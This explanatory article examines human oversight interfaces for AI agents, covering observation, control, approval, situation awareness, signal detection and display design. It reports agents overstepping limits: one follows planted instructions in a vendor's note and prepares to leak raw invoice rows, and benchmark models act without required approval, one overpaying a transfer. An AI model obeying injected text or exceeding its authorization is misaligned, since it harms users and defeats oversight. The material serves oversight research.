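# The functions of human oversight interfaces for AI systems: observation, control, approval and feedback

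## What is an oversight interface, and what is a supervisor for?

An oversight interface is the set of displays, controls, requests and reply channels through which a person, the supervisor, oversees an AI system. The supervisor is responsible for noticing when the system goes wrong and acting on it, and is often also its user. Engineers have designed similar interfaces for aircraft, power stations and chemical plants for decades. Interest in oversight interfaces has grown as AI has spread into medicine, hiring and public administration, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Much of the recent work concerns agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions with tools over many steps. Given one instruction, an agent can search an inbox, write a file, change who can open it and send it to someone outside the company.

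*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user gives an agent some supplier invoices to reconcile and tells it to share "summary totals only" with an outside auditor. This is routine work. In a similar task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for agents, the agent compares six invoices line by line with purchase orders and goods receipts, posts only the invoices that match fully, and lists every discrepancy. In Hossain and colleagues' case, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name doesn't reveal that the file contains raw rows. Sending it would still break the user's one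 rule, because the auditor would receive more than summary totals.

What the supervisor can do about this depends on the interface. Observation is the ability to see what the agent is doing. The screen may show only a permission prompt, which is a request to approve one action just before it runs, or it may also show the agent's trace. The trace is the record of the agent's steps, including the moment when the raw rows went into the file. Control is the ability to halt the agent at any point, perhaps on first seeing the odd vendor note, and to delete what it has already produced. Approval is the permission the agent must get before the file is sent. Feedback comes afterwards. The interface may let the supervisor record that text in a vendor's note never counts as an instruction, and later check whether the agent has followed that rule, or it may provide no way to give feedback.

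Supervisors have plenty to do because current models sometimes act without required approval. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, includes tasks in which agents must obtain approval through a review queue before they make certain payments. Google's Gemini carried out twelve actions without prior approval, Anthropic's Opus eleven and OpenAI's Sol eight. In one attempt, Gemini transferred $51,800 when it was authorized to transfer only $43,650.

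### Doing a task and overseeing it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. By this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign someone the role and give them the training and time for it.

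The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job, the AI system that does it or helps with it, the people who work with the system, and the organisation's rules. The oversight layer contains the people responsible for overseeing the task layer, along with their own tools and rules. In a hospital, an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans belongs to the task layer, and so do the radiologists who use it to reach a diagnosis. A senior radiologist who audits those diagnoses works in the oversight layer, as does a safety officer who watches for a gradual decline in the tool's performance.

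One person can hold several of these roles. A radiologist who overrides a wrong output is both using the tool and overseeing it. The invoice user also does both, because they want the report finished and have to decide whether to delay it.

People asked to oversee a task revert quite easily to doing it themselves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve people with grading experience 20 minutes to check a language model's marking of 82 student answers, which leaves less than 15 seconds an answer. They told participants that the university's rules required a person to oversee the system. Most participants still started grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the model's, which they later called inefficient. One explained that "because of the formatting of the answers, I reverted to old habits". On reflection,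 the groups preferred to check a selection, such as answers with full marks or none, and two of the four groups left buttons for accepting or rejecting single tests out of the interfaces they sketched. The researchers did not measure how many errors participants caught, so the workshops provide evidence about habits but little about accuracy.

Oversight also differs in when it takes place. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects or stops a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which developers and managers review many outputs over days or weeks and then retrain the system or reorganise the work. They add compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. Refusing to release report.csv is real-time oversight. It is systemic oversight to notice after a month that vendors' notes keep steering the agent and to change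 how it reads them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that real-time oversight can matter most because it is the last chance to intervene before a decision takes effect. It is also the hardest to sustain, and Gaube and colleagues concede that it may be infeasible where many agents interact.

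### What a supervisor needs, and what an interface can supply

Having a person oversee an AI system does not guarantee that the oversight works. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk, and from this they conclude that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

- Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the supervisor can disregard the ranking. A stop button that does not work gives no causal power at all.
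- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, which risk is close, and which action would avert it.
- Self-control means that the supervisor can decide on any available course and follow through with it. Lack of sleep can take it away, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions are the will to do the job properly, with due regard for everyone whom the system affects.

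All of these come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the context. The invoice case shows that a supervisor can have one without another. A prompt with a working "deny" button gives the supervisor causal power, but if it shows only the file name and the recipient, the supervisor lacks epistemic access to the fact that matters. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. A user who clicks "approve" on the bare prompt is therefore not responsible for the leak in their sense, even though the log will record that user's name. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same arrangement, in which a person has the responsibility for preventing harm but not the means, and onlookers believe that somebody is in control.

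Sterz and colleagues also list factors that help or hinder each condition. The technical design factors are options to intervene, adaptable systems and displays, understandable systems, readable inputs and outputs, and preselection of the cases to review. Each contributes to causal power, epistemic access or both, but none contributes to self-control or fitting intentions. The factors listed for those two conditions include training, motivation, conscientiousness and a well-designed job. The list is illustrative, and Sterz and colleagues say that parts of it still need a good deal of empirical research.

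The division is probably a little too sharp. The groups that Faas and colleagues observed wanted reminders to take breaks, and displays that put first the cases where the AI system was least certain and a person could contribute most. Both are interface features meant to support attention and motivation. But a designer can only encourage attention and motivation, whereas they can build a stop button that works.

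Two cases in the EDPS document show how far the rest depends on the organisation. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Its advisers had the authority to override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, the way the results were presented made them hard to assess, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment. Staff had the formal power to reject a notice and understood enough to do so, but their performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many went out without proper review. A better interface might have helped the Polish advisers somewhat, but it would probably have done little for Robodebt.

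### Situation awareness

A supervisor can have access to every relevant fact on a screen and still not understand the situation. Human factors researchers call this understanding situation awareness. Mica Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) describes three levels of it: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next.

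With the trace open, the invoice supervisor can perceive that the agent selected raw rows and wrote a file. To understand what this means, the supervisor has to connect those two entries and compare them with the restriction the user stated at the start. Only then can the supervisor foresee that approving the request will give the auditor the raw rows. Hossain and colleagues observe that a plain prompt omits the evidence for this, while a full chronological log includes it but leaves the reader to work out which steps bear on the request. Their own design states the connection in a sentence above the buttons, and in their experiment unsafe approvals fell as the display showed more of this information.

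Situation awareness also takes time to build. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) notes that operators of manually controlled plants may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the process is doing. A supervisor interrupted by a prompt during other work doesn't have this time to prepare.

### Catching errors as signal detection

Even a well-informed supervisor has to tell harmful actions from harmless ones on incomplete evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats this as a signal detection problem, in which the supervisor gathers cues until there is enough evidence to intervene. Gaube and colleagues take the same view. A single accuracy score combines how well a person can tell the two kinds of action apart and how readily that person says no, while signal detection separates them.

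Suppose that the invoice agent makes 1,000 requests in a month, and that 20 of them would do harm. The counts are invented.

| Supervisor's decision | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 15 | 49 |
| Approved | 5 | 931 |
| Total | 20 | 980 |

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the supervisor detects and blocks, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the supervisor blocks, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Accuracy is 94.6%, but a supervisor who approved everything would score 98%.

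The decision threshold is the amount of evidence at which the supervisor blocks. Lowering it raises both rates. A more suspicious person with the same screen and the same skill might block 18 of the harmful requests (90%) and 147 of the harmless ones (15%). In the standard model, the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve for harmless actions and another of equal width for harmful ones, and the distance between the two curves measures the ability to tell them apart:

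d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For both supervisors, d′ is about 2.3. The suspicious one makes three more catches but also raises 98 more false alarms. An interface that showed the file's history clearly could raise d′. For example, 19 catches with the original 49 false alarms would put it at about 3.3.

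The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If p is the probability that an action is harmful, blocking is worthwhile when p times the severity of allowing a harmful action exceeds (1 − p) times the severity of a needless stop. If a leak is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the supervisor should block at any probability above 1%. Most of the blocked requests may then be harmless, as 49 of the 64 in the table are, and a supervisor who keeps finding that blocked requests were harmless has some reason to grow more lenient.

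A low catch rate can have several causes, which the rate alone cannot distinguish. Gaube and colleagues separate three requirements for successful monitoring: the relevant cue must be available, the supervisor must notice it, and the supervisor must interpret it correctly. A bare prompt for report.csv does not provide the relevant cue, so training the supervisor to be more vigilant would not fix the problem.

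### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Supervisors also check less than they could. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones. Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is especially likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational to focus on other things. If nothing bad happens for a while, supervisors can develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". They look at fewer cues and catch a smaller share of errors, even though the display hasn't changed. The EDPS adds that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

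Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, had made a broader argument forty years earlier. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not think how to automate. These are mostly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which deteriorates without use, and it requires more skill than usual because something is probably already wrong with the process. When monitoring, even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in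 training people.

As remedies, she suggested using alarms to detect rare events and designing automatic systems to fail obviously, so that they don't mask a fault until it is beyond control. She also suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice if that isn't possible.

Bainbridge wrote about process plants and flight decks, and she reasoned from earlier studies rather than running an experiment. Her point about skill applies fairly well to agents: somebody who has not matched an invoice for two years will probably be slower to see that one is wrong, though how much skill people lose would have to be measured. Her strongest claim, that the monitor's task is "impossible", applies less well. She argued that a computer following fully specified rules decides faster, and on more factors, than anyone can check in real time, so a person can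 judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. The invoice supervisor can stop the leak without redoing the matching, by comparing one attachment with one restriction, which can take seconds if the display shows where the attachment came from. But a supervisor who has to check whether the agent matched several thousand invoice lines correctly is close to the position that Bainbridge described.

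## Into which functions can oversight be divided?

The four functions in the invoice case (observation, control, approval and feedback) resemble those in older lists by automation researchers of what people and machines do when they work together. Some of these lists divide authority over a single decision, some divide the supervisor's work, and others divide the machine's work.

### Ten levels of automation

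Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They did not think that anyone could yet build a fully autonomous machine for such work, so they described a range of intermediate arrangements in a table of ten levels. Later authors usually shorten the table, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out. In the short version, the levels are roughly these:

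1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, and then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
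9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The levels divide authority over one decision. Levels 5 and 6 matter most for oversight, and they differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose the invoice supervisor is at lunch when the agent proposes to send report.csv. At level 5 the file isn't sent, and at level 6 it goes to the auditor once the time runs out. At levels 7 to 9 the machine is equally free to act, and only the supervisor's chance of finding out changes. No level covers feedback, because Sheridan and Verplank made the table for "a single elemental decisive step", and feedback concerns later steps.

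The original three-page table had one column for the person's part and another for the computer's, with arrows between them. It listed elements such as requesting options, selecting an action, approving it and starting it. Johnson and colleagues found that the table has no stop function, even though at level 6 the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", which implies that somebody is watching and can stop it. The short version omits the person's column.

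Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form a scale. A machine that only lists options seems to have less autonomy than one that picks an action. But if the machine filters the list and the person has no other way to learn the options, the machine may hold more of the power.

Agents add a further problem because one run contains many steps, which can be at different levels. The invoice agent might send files at level 5 but match invoices at level 8, where the user learns what it did only by opening the trace. Calling it a "level 5 agent" would draw attention away from the step that put the raw rows into the file. Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan, who was surprised at how seriously people took the published levels.

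### The supervisor's tasks

Sheridan's other list covers what a supervisor does over a whole job. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, report on a workshop about systems that a person directs through a computer, such as power stations and modern aircraft. They describe a cycle of five steps:

- Planning means deciding what the computer should do automatically and when to shut it down.
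- Instructing means programming the plan into the computer.
- Monitoring means watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments to its settings.
- Intervening means breaking into the automatic operation to stop a task, start a new one or take emergency action by hand.
- Learning means drawing on experience to plan better.

The cycle contains loops of different lengths. Small adjustments happen during monitoring, with little or no delay. After intervening, the supervisor often has to instruct the computer again, which takes longer. Lessons from experience reach the planning step only at long intervals.

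Sheridan's wording varied between works. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) uses "teach" instead of "instruct" and adds discovering when the machine has failed or finished. *Automation* (Sheridan) uses "programming" and adds diagnosing problems. Both additions come between monitoring and intervening, when the supervisor has to work out what the display means.

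Monitoring corresponds to observation, and intervening corresponds to control, although Sheridan and Hennessy count small corrections as monitoring. Their simplest example of supervisory control is an elevator operator who sees a passenger about to enter and presses the "door open" button, which stops the automatic closing and reopens the door. Learning covers only half of feedback, because the supervisor gets better at the job but the machine changes only when the supervisor plans and instructs again.

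The cycle has no step for approval. In supervisory control in the strict sense, the computer acts on what Sheridan and Hennessy call "blanket authorization", and the supervisor intervenes when necessary. This suits a power station, where an automatic controller makes adjustments too often for anyone to approve each one. Sending a file to an outsider, however, is a separate action, so an AI agent can wait for approval before doing it.

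### The machine's four stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, instead divide the machine's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. They pair these stages with the ten levels of automation, so a system can be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at another. Designers can use the model to decide which functions to automate and how far.

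The invoice agent acquires information when it reads the invoices and the vendor's note, analyses it when it compares figures, decides when it selects rows for the report, and acts when it sends the file. The planted instructions enter at the first stage and alter what the agent decides, but the permission prompt appears only before it acts. The stages are useful for finding such mismatches, but they do not describe the supervisor's work, since a person could observe, stop or approve something at any of them. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it, which is a good reason to describe the supervisor's work separately.

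### Three tests for four functions

Three questions separate the four functions: which way information flows, who takes the initiative, and what happens if the supervisor does nothing.

| Function | Information flow | Initiative | If the supervisor does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | System to supervisor | Either side | The system carries on, and the supervisor does not know what it is doing |
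| Control | Supervisor to system | Supervisor | The system carries on |
| Approval | Request to supervisor, answer to system | System | The action does not happen |
| Feedback | Supervisor to system, and results back to supervisor | Either side | Later behaviour does not benefit from the supervisor's judgment |

Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, describes a similar exchange between a person and a remote robot. The person sends goals, constraints, plans and orders. The robot reports what it has accomplished and where it has run into difficulty, and sends raw sensor data when the person asks for them. Observation can therefore begin with a report from the system or a request from the supervisor.

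The classification of doubtful cases depends mostly on the last column. A veto window, in which the system announces an action and the supervisor can refuse it, resembles approval but is a form of control, because the action goes ahead if the supervisor is away. A permission prompt that counts as a yes after 30 seconds is also control, however its buttons are labelled. Standing rules can belong to either function. A rule that forbids the agent to send files outside the company is control exercised in advance, while a rule that makes the agent ask first sets up an approval.

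Each function has its own requirements and tends to fail in its own way.

| Function | What it requires | Typical failure | Failure in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The relevant facts, in time and in a form that the supervisor can interpret | The decisive fact is missing or buried | The prompt shows the file name and the recipient but not the raw rows |
| Control | A means to stop, correct or undo that works, and the time, skill and authority to use it | The supervisor acts too late, or the action does not repair the harm | The user finds the raw rows after the auditor has received them |
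| Approval | A system that waits, a request that shows what a yes would allow, and a person who is free to refuse | The person says yes without judging, or the system does not ask | The user approves sending report.csv and unknowingly breaks the totals-only rule |
| Feedback | A judgment, a route from it to later behaviour, and news of the result | The judgment changes nothing, or changes the wrong thing | The user refuses the request, and next month the agent obeys another vendor's note |

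Control and approval both depend on observation. A user who cannot see the raw rows can still press "stop" or "deny", but only out of general suspicion. Gaube and colleagues include this dependence in their account of intervention. To be able to act, the overseer needs authority, skill, willingness, coordination with others and a correct understanding of the situation, which comes from monitoring. The action must also be feasible, meaning that it is available, addresses the risk at hand and does not take too much time or effort. Johnson and colleagues list similar needs for approval, where the person depends on the computer for the action itself, the reasoning behind it and the computer's level of confidence.

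An interface can offer observation without the other functions, but then the supervisor can only watch. Control can also help observation. For example, pausing the invoice agent would give its user time to read the trace before the agent acts again.

Feedback needs both a judgment and a way for that judgment to affect later behaviour. Clicking "deny" on the invoice prompt expresses a judgment but doesn't show whether the user objected to the file, the recipient or the timing. Even a clear reason has no effect if nothing stores it or passes it on. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a radiologist changes one report that the AI tool got wrong, which helps one patient. So that the judgment also affects future cases, the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital team and reports the problem to the vendor.

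When different people carry out different functions, it is important to say who does what. Gaube and colleagues documented the oversight of a hiring system and found that its two official overseers might each leave the job to the other.

### Would two functions be enough?

Gaube and colleagues use only two basic processes: monitoring, which provides epistemic access, and intervention, which exercises causal power. On this account, approval is a kind of control, because refusing a request is one way to stop an action. Much of feedback is also control, since retraining the system counts as an intervention.

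This simpler division has advantages. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and the same two processes recur in each, although the screens and the time pressure differ greatly. The division also makes clear that somebody must notice a risk and then have the power to reduce it. Two processes may well be enough for judging whether an organisation's oversight makes sense as a whole.

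These categories are probably too few for designing an interface, because a stop button and a permission prompt fail in opposite ways when nobody is paying attention. In the invented month of 1,000 requests, 20 would do harm. If the agent acts unless someone stops it, an absent supervisor blocks none of the requests, harmful or harmless. If the agent has to wait for approval, an absent supervisor blocks all 1,000, which gives a catch rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 100%. The approval system looks much safer, but it halts the work, so somebody will soon have to start answering. If that person approves everything, both rates fall to zero, as they would with an unwatched stop button. A designer therefore has to make a stop button quick to reach when something looks wrong, and a permission prompt worth reading even when everything looks fine.

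Feedback should be a separate function for a similar reason. Stopping report.csv affects one file, but feedback that changes how the agent treats vendors' notes may affect every later run, including runs where the change is a mistake.

### What developers do before, during and after a run

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) divides oversight by when it happens. In July and August 2025, the researchers interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each about agents that write code. Twelve used such agents every day. The researchers let the developers explain what oversight meant to them instead of giving them a definition, and found four forms of oversight work.

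**Control set beforehand.** Before handing over a task, developers decide how much the agent may do on its own, bar it from certain code libraries and list things it must never delete. Some also maintain a file of instructions about the project, which one developer called "the most important asset". Some developers spent a long time on configuration, while others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over the agent in any case. Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute this partly to a habit of relying on prompts instead of custom instructions. One developer had to get the agent through another team, which had probably also chosen the model.

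In **joint planning**, the developer and the agent draft a plan together and break the task into small pieces that the developer can test separately. If the agent still misunderstands the task, the developer may write the crucial lines of code. One developer had learned not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because it would make an important technical decision in one part and a conflicting one hours later. It is hard to know how much detail to give. Another developer described telling an agent to go from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent builds exactly that route, but a good programmer would also see the need for a setting that controls how long the stop lasts.

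**Live monitoring.** Developers rarely watched the agent as it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did mostly skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Even then, correcting the agent mid-task often seemed inefficient, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the careful planning explains the lack of monitoring, since small tasks finish quickly and developers can wait for the result.

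**Later review.** The developers talked about later review more than anything else. They compared the new code with the old, ran tests and sometimes asked another model to judge the output. How closely they looked depended on what the code was for. One approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing was hard because they had not written the code and understood it less well. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. After every correction, they felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

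To cope with the volume, developers used shortcuts in later review. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. When they did not know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they all "looked legit". Another felt more confident when two agents given the same prompt agreed.

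Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read, but they do not determine which ones are safe. The invoice case is a reason to worry about relying on the plan, because the agent would have planned to send summary totals and departed from that plan only after reading the vendor's note. The problem was different in the Go example, where the developer had all the information on the screen but lacked the knowledge to interpret it. The number of errors that got past the shortcuts is unknown because the study relied on interviews and did not test the developers' code.

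These forms of work do not correspond one-to-one to the four functions. A list of things the agent must never delete is control set in advance, and planning includes approval if the agent waits for permission to start. Live monitoring combines observation with control. Later review starts with observation and can lead to a correction, or to feedback if the developer changes the instruction file for future runs.

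The interviews show that much of the work happens before the agent acts, as in Sheridan's planning and instructing steps. The four functions cover rules and approvals from this period, but not how the supervisor decides what the agent should do. The later steps depend on that decision. If the user had not asked for "summary totals only", there might be nothing wrong with sending report.csv. Whether such preparation counts as oversight depends partly on how oversight is defined. Dhanorkar and colleagues concede that some of it looks like ordinary good engineering, and they do not propose to redefine oversight to include it. But they report that developers sometimes did it explicitly to prevent failures.

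The evidence for the fourfold division is modest. The interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after a run, so a division by time was likely. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the division "a useful organizing device", and they disagreed at first about whether to merge the two kinds of work before a run into one category, control. However, developers distinguished joint planning from live monitoring without being prompted. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the study sought out heavy users. The finding that hardly anyone watches an agent at work may not hold for agents that run for many hours on a task nobody has broken into smaller steps.

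### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight, which Gaube and colleagues describe as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite Article 14(4)(a) as the source of a duty to understand a system's limitations and detect anomalies. Of the four functions, this duty falls under observation, and the Go example suggests that it requires more than a display.

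Dhanorkar and colleagues expect tension between the legal duty and the shortcuts developers use to save time. They argue that organisations must ensure people working with high-risk systems have enough situation awareness and epistemic access to resist automation bias. They also object that such legal frameworks assume oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice.

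## What must the interface show, and when should it alert?

Live observation lets a supervisor prevent harm while a system is working, which reading a trace after the task does not. The supervisor has to notice signs of trouble in time, often while doing other work. Most of the evidence comes from decades of testing displays and alarms on people in control rooms, cockpits and simulated military vehicles.

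### Three ways to miss a sign of trouble

Gaube and colleagues set three requirements for monitoring: a cue must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. Any one of these can fail while the other two are met.

Information can be unavailable to the user even when the system contains every fact. Gaube and colleagues point out that cues may be hidden, arrive late or be scattered across several systems. In the invoice case, the totals-only rule is in the user's chat with the agent, the planted instructions are in the vendor's note, and the raw rows are in report.csv. A user could have all three open and see nothing odd in any of them, because the cue is the conflict between them, which no screen displays.

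Detection fails when the cue is on the screen and the supervisor doesn't notice it. For example, a supervisor can miss the line about copying raw rows if the trace scrolls past at a few lines a second and that line is in the same grey type as 200 harmless ones. Gaube and colleagues suggest clearer layouts, alerts ranked by importance, and training on which cues to look for.

The supervisor may also notice the cue but misread it. A user might see the agent follow the instructions in the vendor's note and think it is just being helpful to a supplier, not knowing that text in a note can be an attack. Interpretation depends on the supervisor's experience, prior beliefs and view of the consequences of intervening needlessly. Clear standards for what counts as a problem and feedback on how earlier judgments turned out can help.

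Adding information to the display after a missed error helps if the supervisor lacked that information. But it also gives the supervisor more to search through, which can make errors harder to detect.

### Ecological interface design: showing the constraints

*Ecological interface design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) sets out a method for deciding what a display should contain. It distinguishes three ways people control a process. In skilled behaviour, they respond directly to what they see, as in steering. In rule-based behaviour, they match a familiar sign to a known response. In knowledge-based behaviour, they reason from an understanding of how the process works. A display should support all three without forcing people to reason harder than the task requires. Reasoning matters most when something happens that the designers did not foresee, because there is no procedure for it and perhaps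 no alarm.

The designer first describes the process at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. Rasmussen called this an abstraction hierarchy. Vicente's early test case, in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, was a simulated plant with two water reservoirs. The right-hand column below applies the same scheme to the invoice task.

| Level | Reservoir plant | Invoice task |
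|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Deliver enough water at the right temperature | Reconcile the invoices and inform the auditor |
| Governing constraints | Conservation of mass and energy | Payments match orders and receipts; only totals leave the company |
| General functions | Storing, pumping, heating | Matching, posting, summarising, sending |
| Components | Valves, pumps, heaters | Accounting system, mailbox, file tool |
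| Physical details | Positions and settings | Particular rows, files and addresses |

Moving up the table explains why something is there, and moving down explains how it works. Conventional displays mostly cover the lower rows, with a gauge for each pump and valve. An ecological display also covers the upper rows and draws the relations between them. For a reservoir, the main relation is

change in volume per second = inflow − outflow

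If 10 litres flow into a reservoir each second and 7 flow out, it should gain 3. If it seems to gain only 1, 2 litres a second are unaccounted for. Every reading may still be within its normal range, and an alarm with a fixed limit for each gauge would then stay silent. An operator with separate gauges would have to do the subtraction mentally. An ecological display can draw inflow and outflow as two bars and join their ends with a line whose slope should match the movement of the water level. The operator can then see a mismatch without calculating, even if no designer thought of a leak. A faulty sensor would also produce a mismatch, so the operator still has to find the cause.

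Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested the method with six crews of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator of their own type of plant. They compared three displays of the turbine side. The traditional display reproduced the old wall panels as diagrams of pipes and pumps, the advanced display added small trend graphs, and the ecological display added information about flows of mass and energy. Crews worked through six scenarios, and plant procedures covered the faults in only three of them. A process expert awarded up to three points for each item on a list of desired actions, with separate scores for the periods before and after the first alarm.

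The ecological display had a clear advantage when operators were monitoring for unanticipated faults, before any alarm had sounded. It made no difference to the other tasks, although the researchers had expected a broader benefit. All three conditions used the same alarm displays, so operators may have relied on those once an alarm had sounded. With only six crews, the experiment could also have missed smaller effects.

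In a test closer to software, *Ecological interface design and computer network management* compared two displays using a simulation of the University of Toronto's 220-node campus network. The first showed mainly physical information, and the second added functional information. People detected faults faster with the second display. When there were many faults, they also found more of them and diagnosed them more accurately.

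These results suggest that an agent's display should show the limits on the task next to what the agent is doing. In the *Bank-World* case, where Gemini transferred $51,800 but was authorized to transfer only $43,650, the display would show a balance of −$8,150. For the invoice agent, it could show "auditor may receive: totals" beside "attachment contains: line items".

Office work is harder to analyse than a power station, though, because some of its constraints are rules set by the user, such as the totals-only rule, rather than physical laws such as the conservation of mass. A display cannot check a rule that nobody has stated. Designers can probably list the main constraints for accounting, but they can hardly do so for an agent that accepts any instruction.

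### The transparency model: showing goals, reasons and predictions

Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a different method in 2014, the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model. They took Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and worked out what an agent's display must provide for each. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the resulting layers:

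- **Level 1** covers the agent's current state, goals and plans. The invoice agent's display might read "preparing report.csv for the auditor".
- **Level 2** covers its reasons and the constraints it has considered: "including line items because the vendor's note requests them".
- **Level 3** covers its predictions and how uncertain they are: "the auditor will receive 340 line items".

In this example, level 2 would expose the attack if the displayed reason is the real one. The levels are independent, so a designer can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggested that showing the proposed action and its predicted outcome might be enough in an emergency. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) points out that nobody had tested this.

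The best-known experiment is in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Students directed a group of unmanned vehicles while an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. They completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. The approximate figures for the plainest display are derived from the acceptance and rejection rates that Bhaskara gives.

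| Display | Accepted the recommendation when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The right-hand column shows the catch rate. The false alarm rate (correct recommendations rejected) fell from 24% to 11%. Calculated from these averages, d′ rises from about 0.8 to 1.6 and then 2.1, so the students got better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones rather than merely becoming more suspicious. They took no longer to decide and did not report a higher workload.

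Other experiments give less reason for optimism about catching errors. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions, choosing between two vehicles with help from an automated adviser that was right 75% of the time. A fuller display showed how the adviser calculated its scores and which conditions, such as rain, it took into account. With this display the students accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster and found the work easier, but they rejected no more of the wrong advice. Their d′, a measure of how well they told correct advice from wrong, rose, but so did their bias towards agreeing.

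The screen showed evidence of the adviser's mistakes. For example, if the adviser had not accounted for the rain, its graph had no rain symbol. The students who accepted this advice must have failed to notice the cue or to interpret it, and a missing symbol is easy to overlook. The fuller display may also have looked reassuring.

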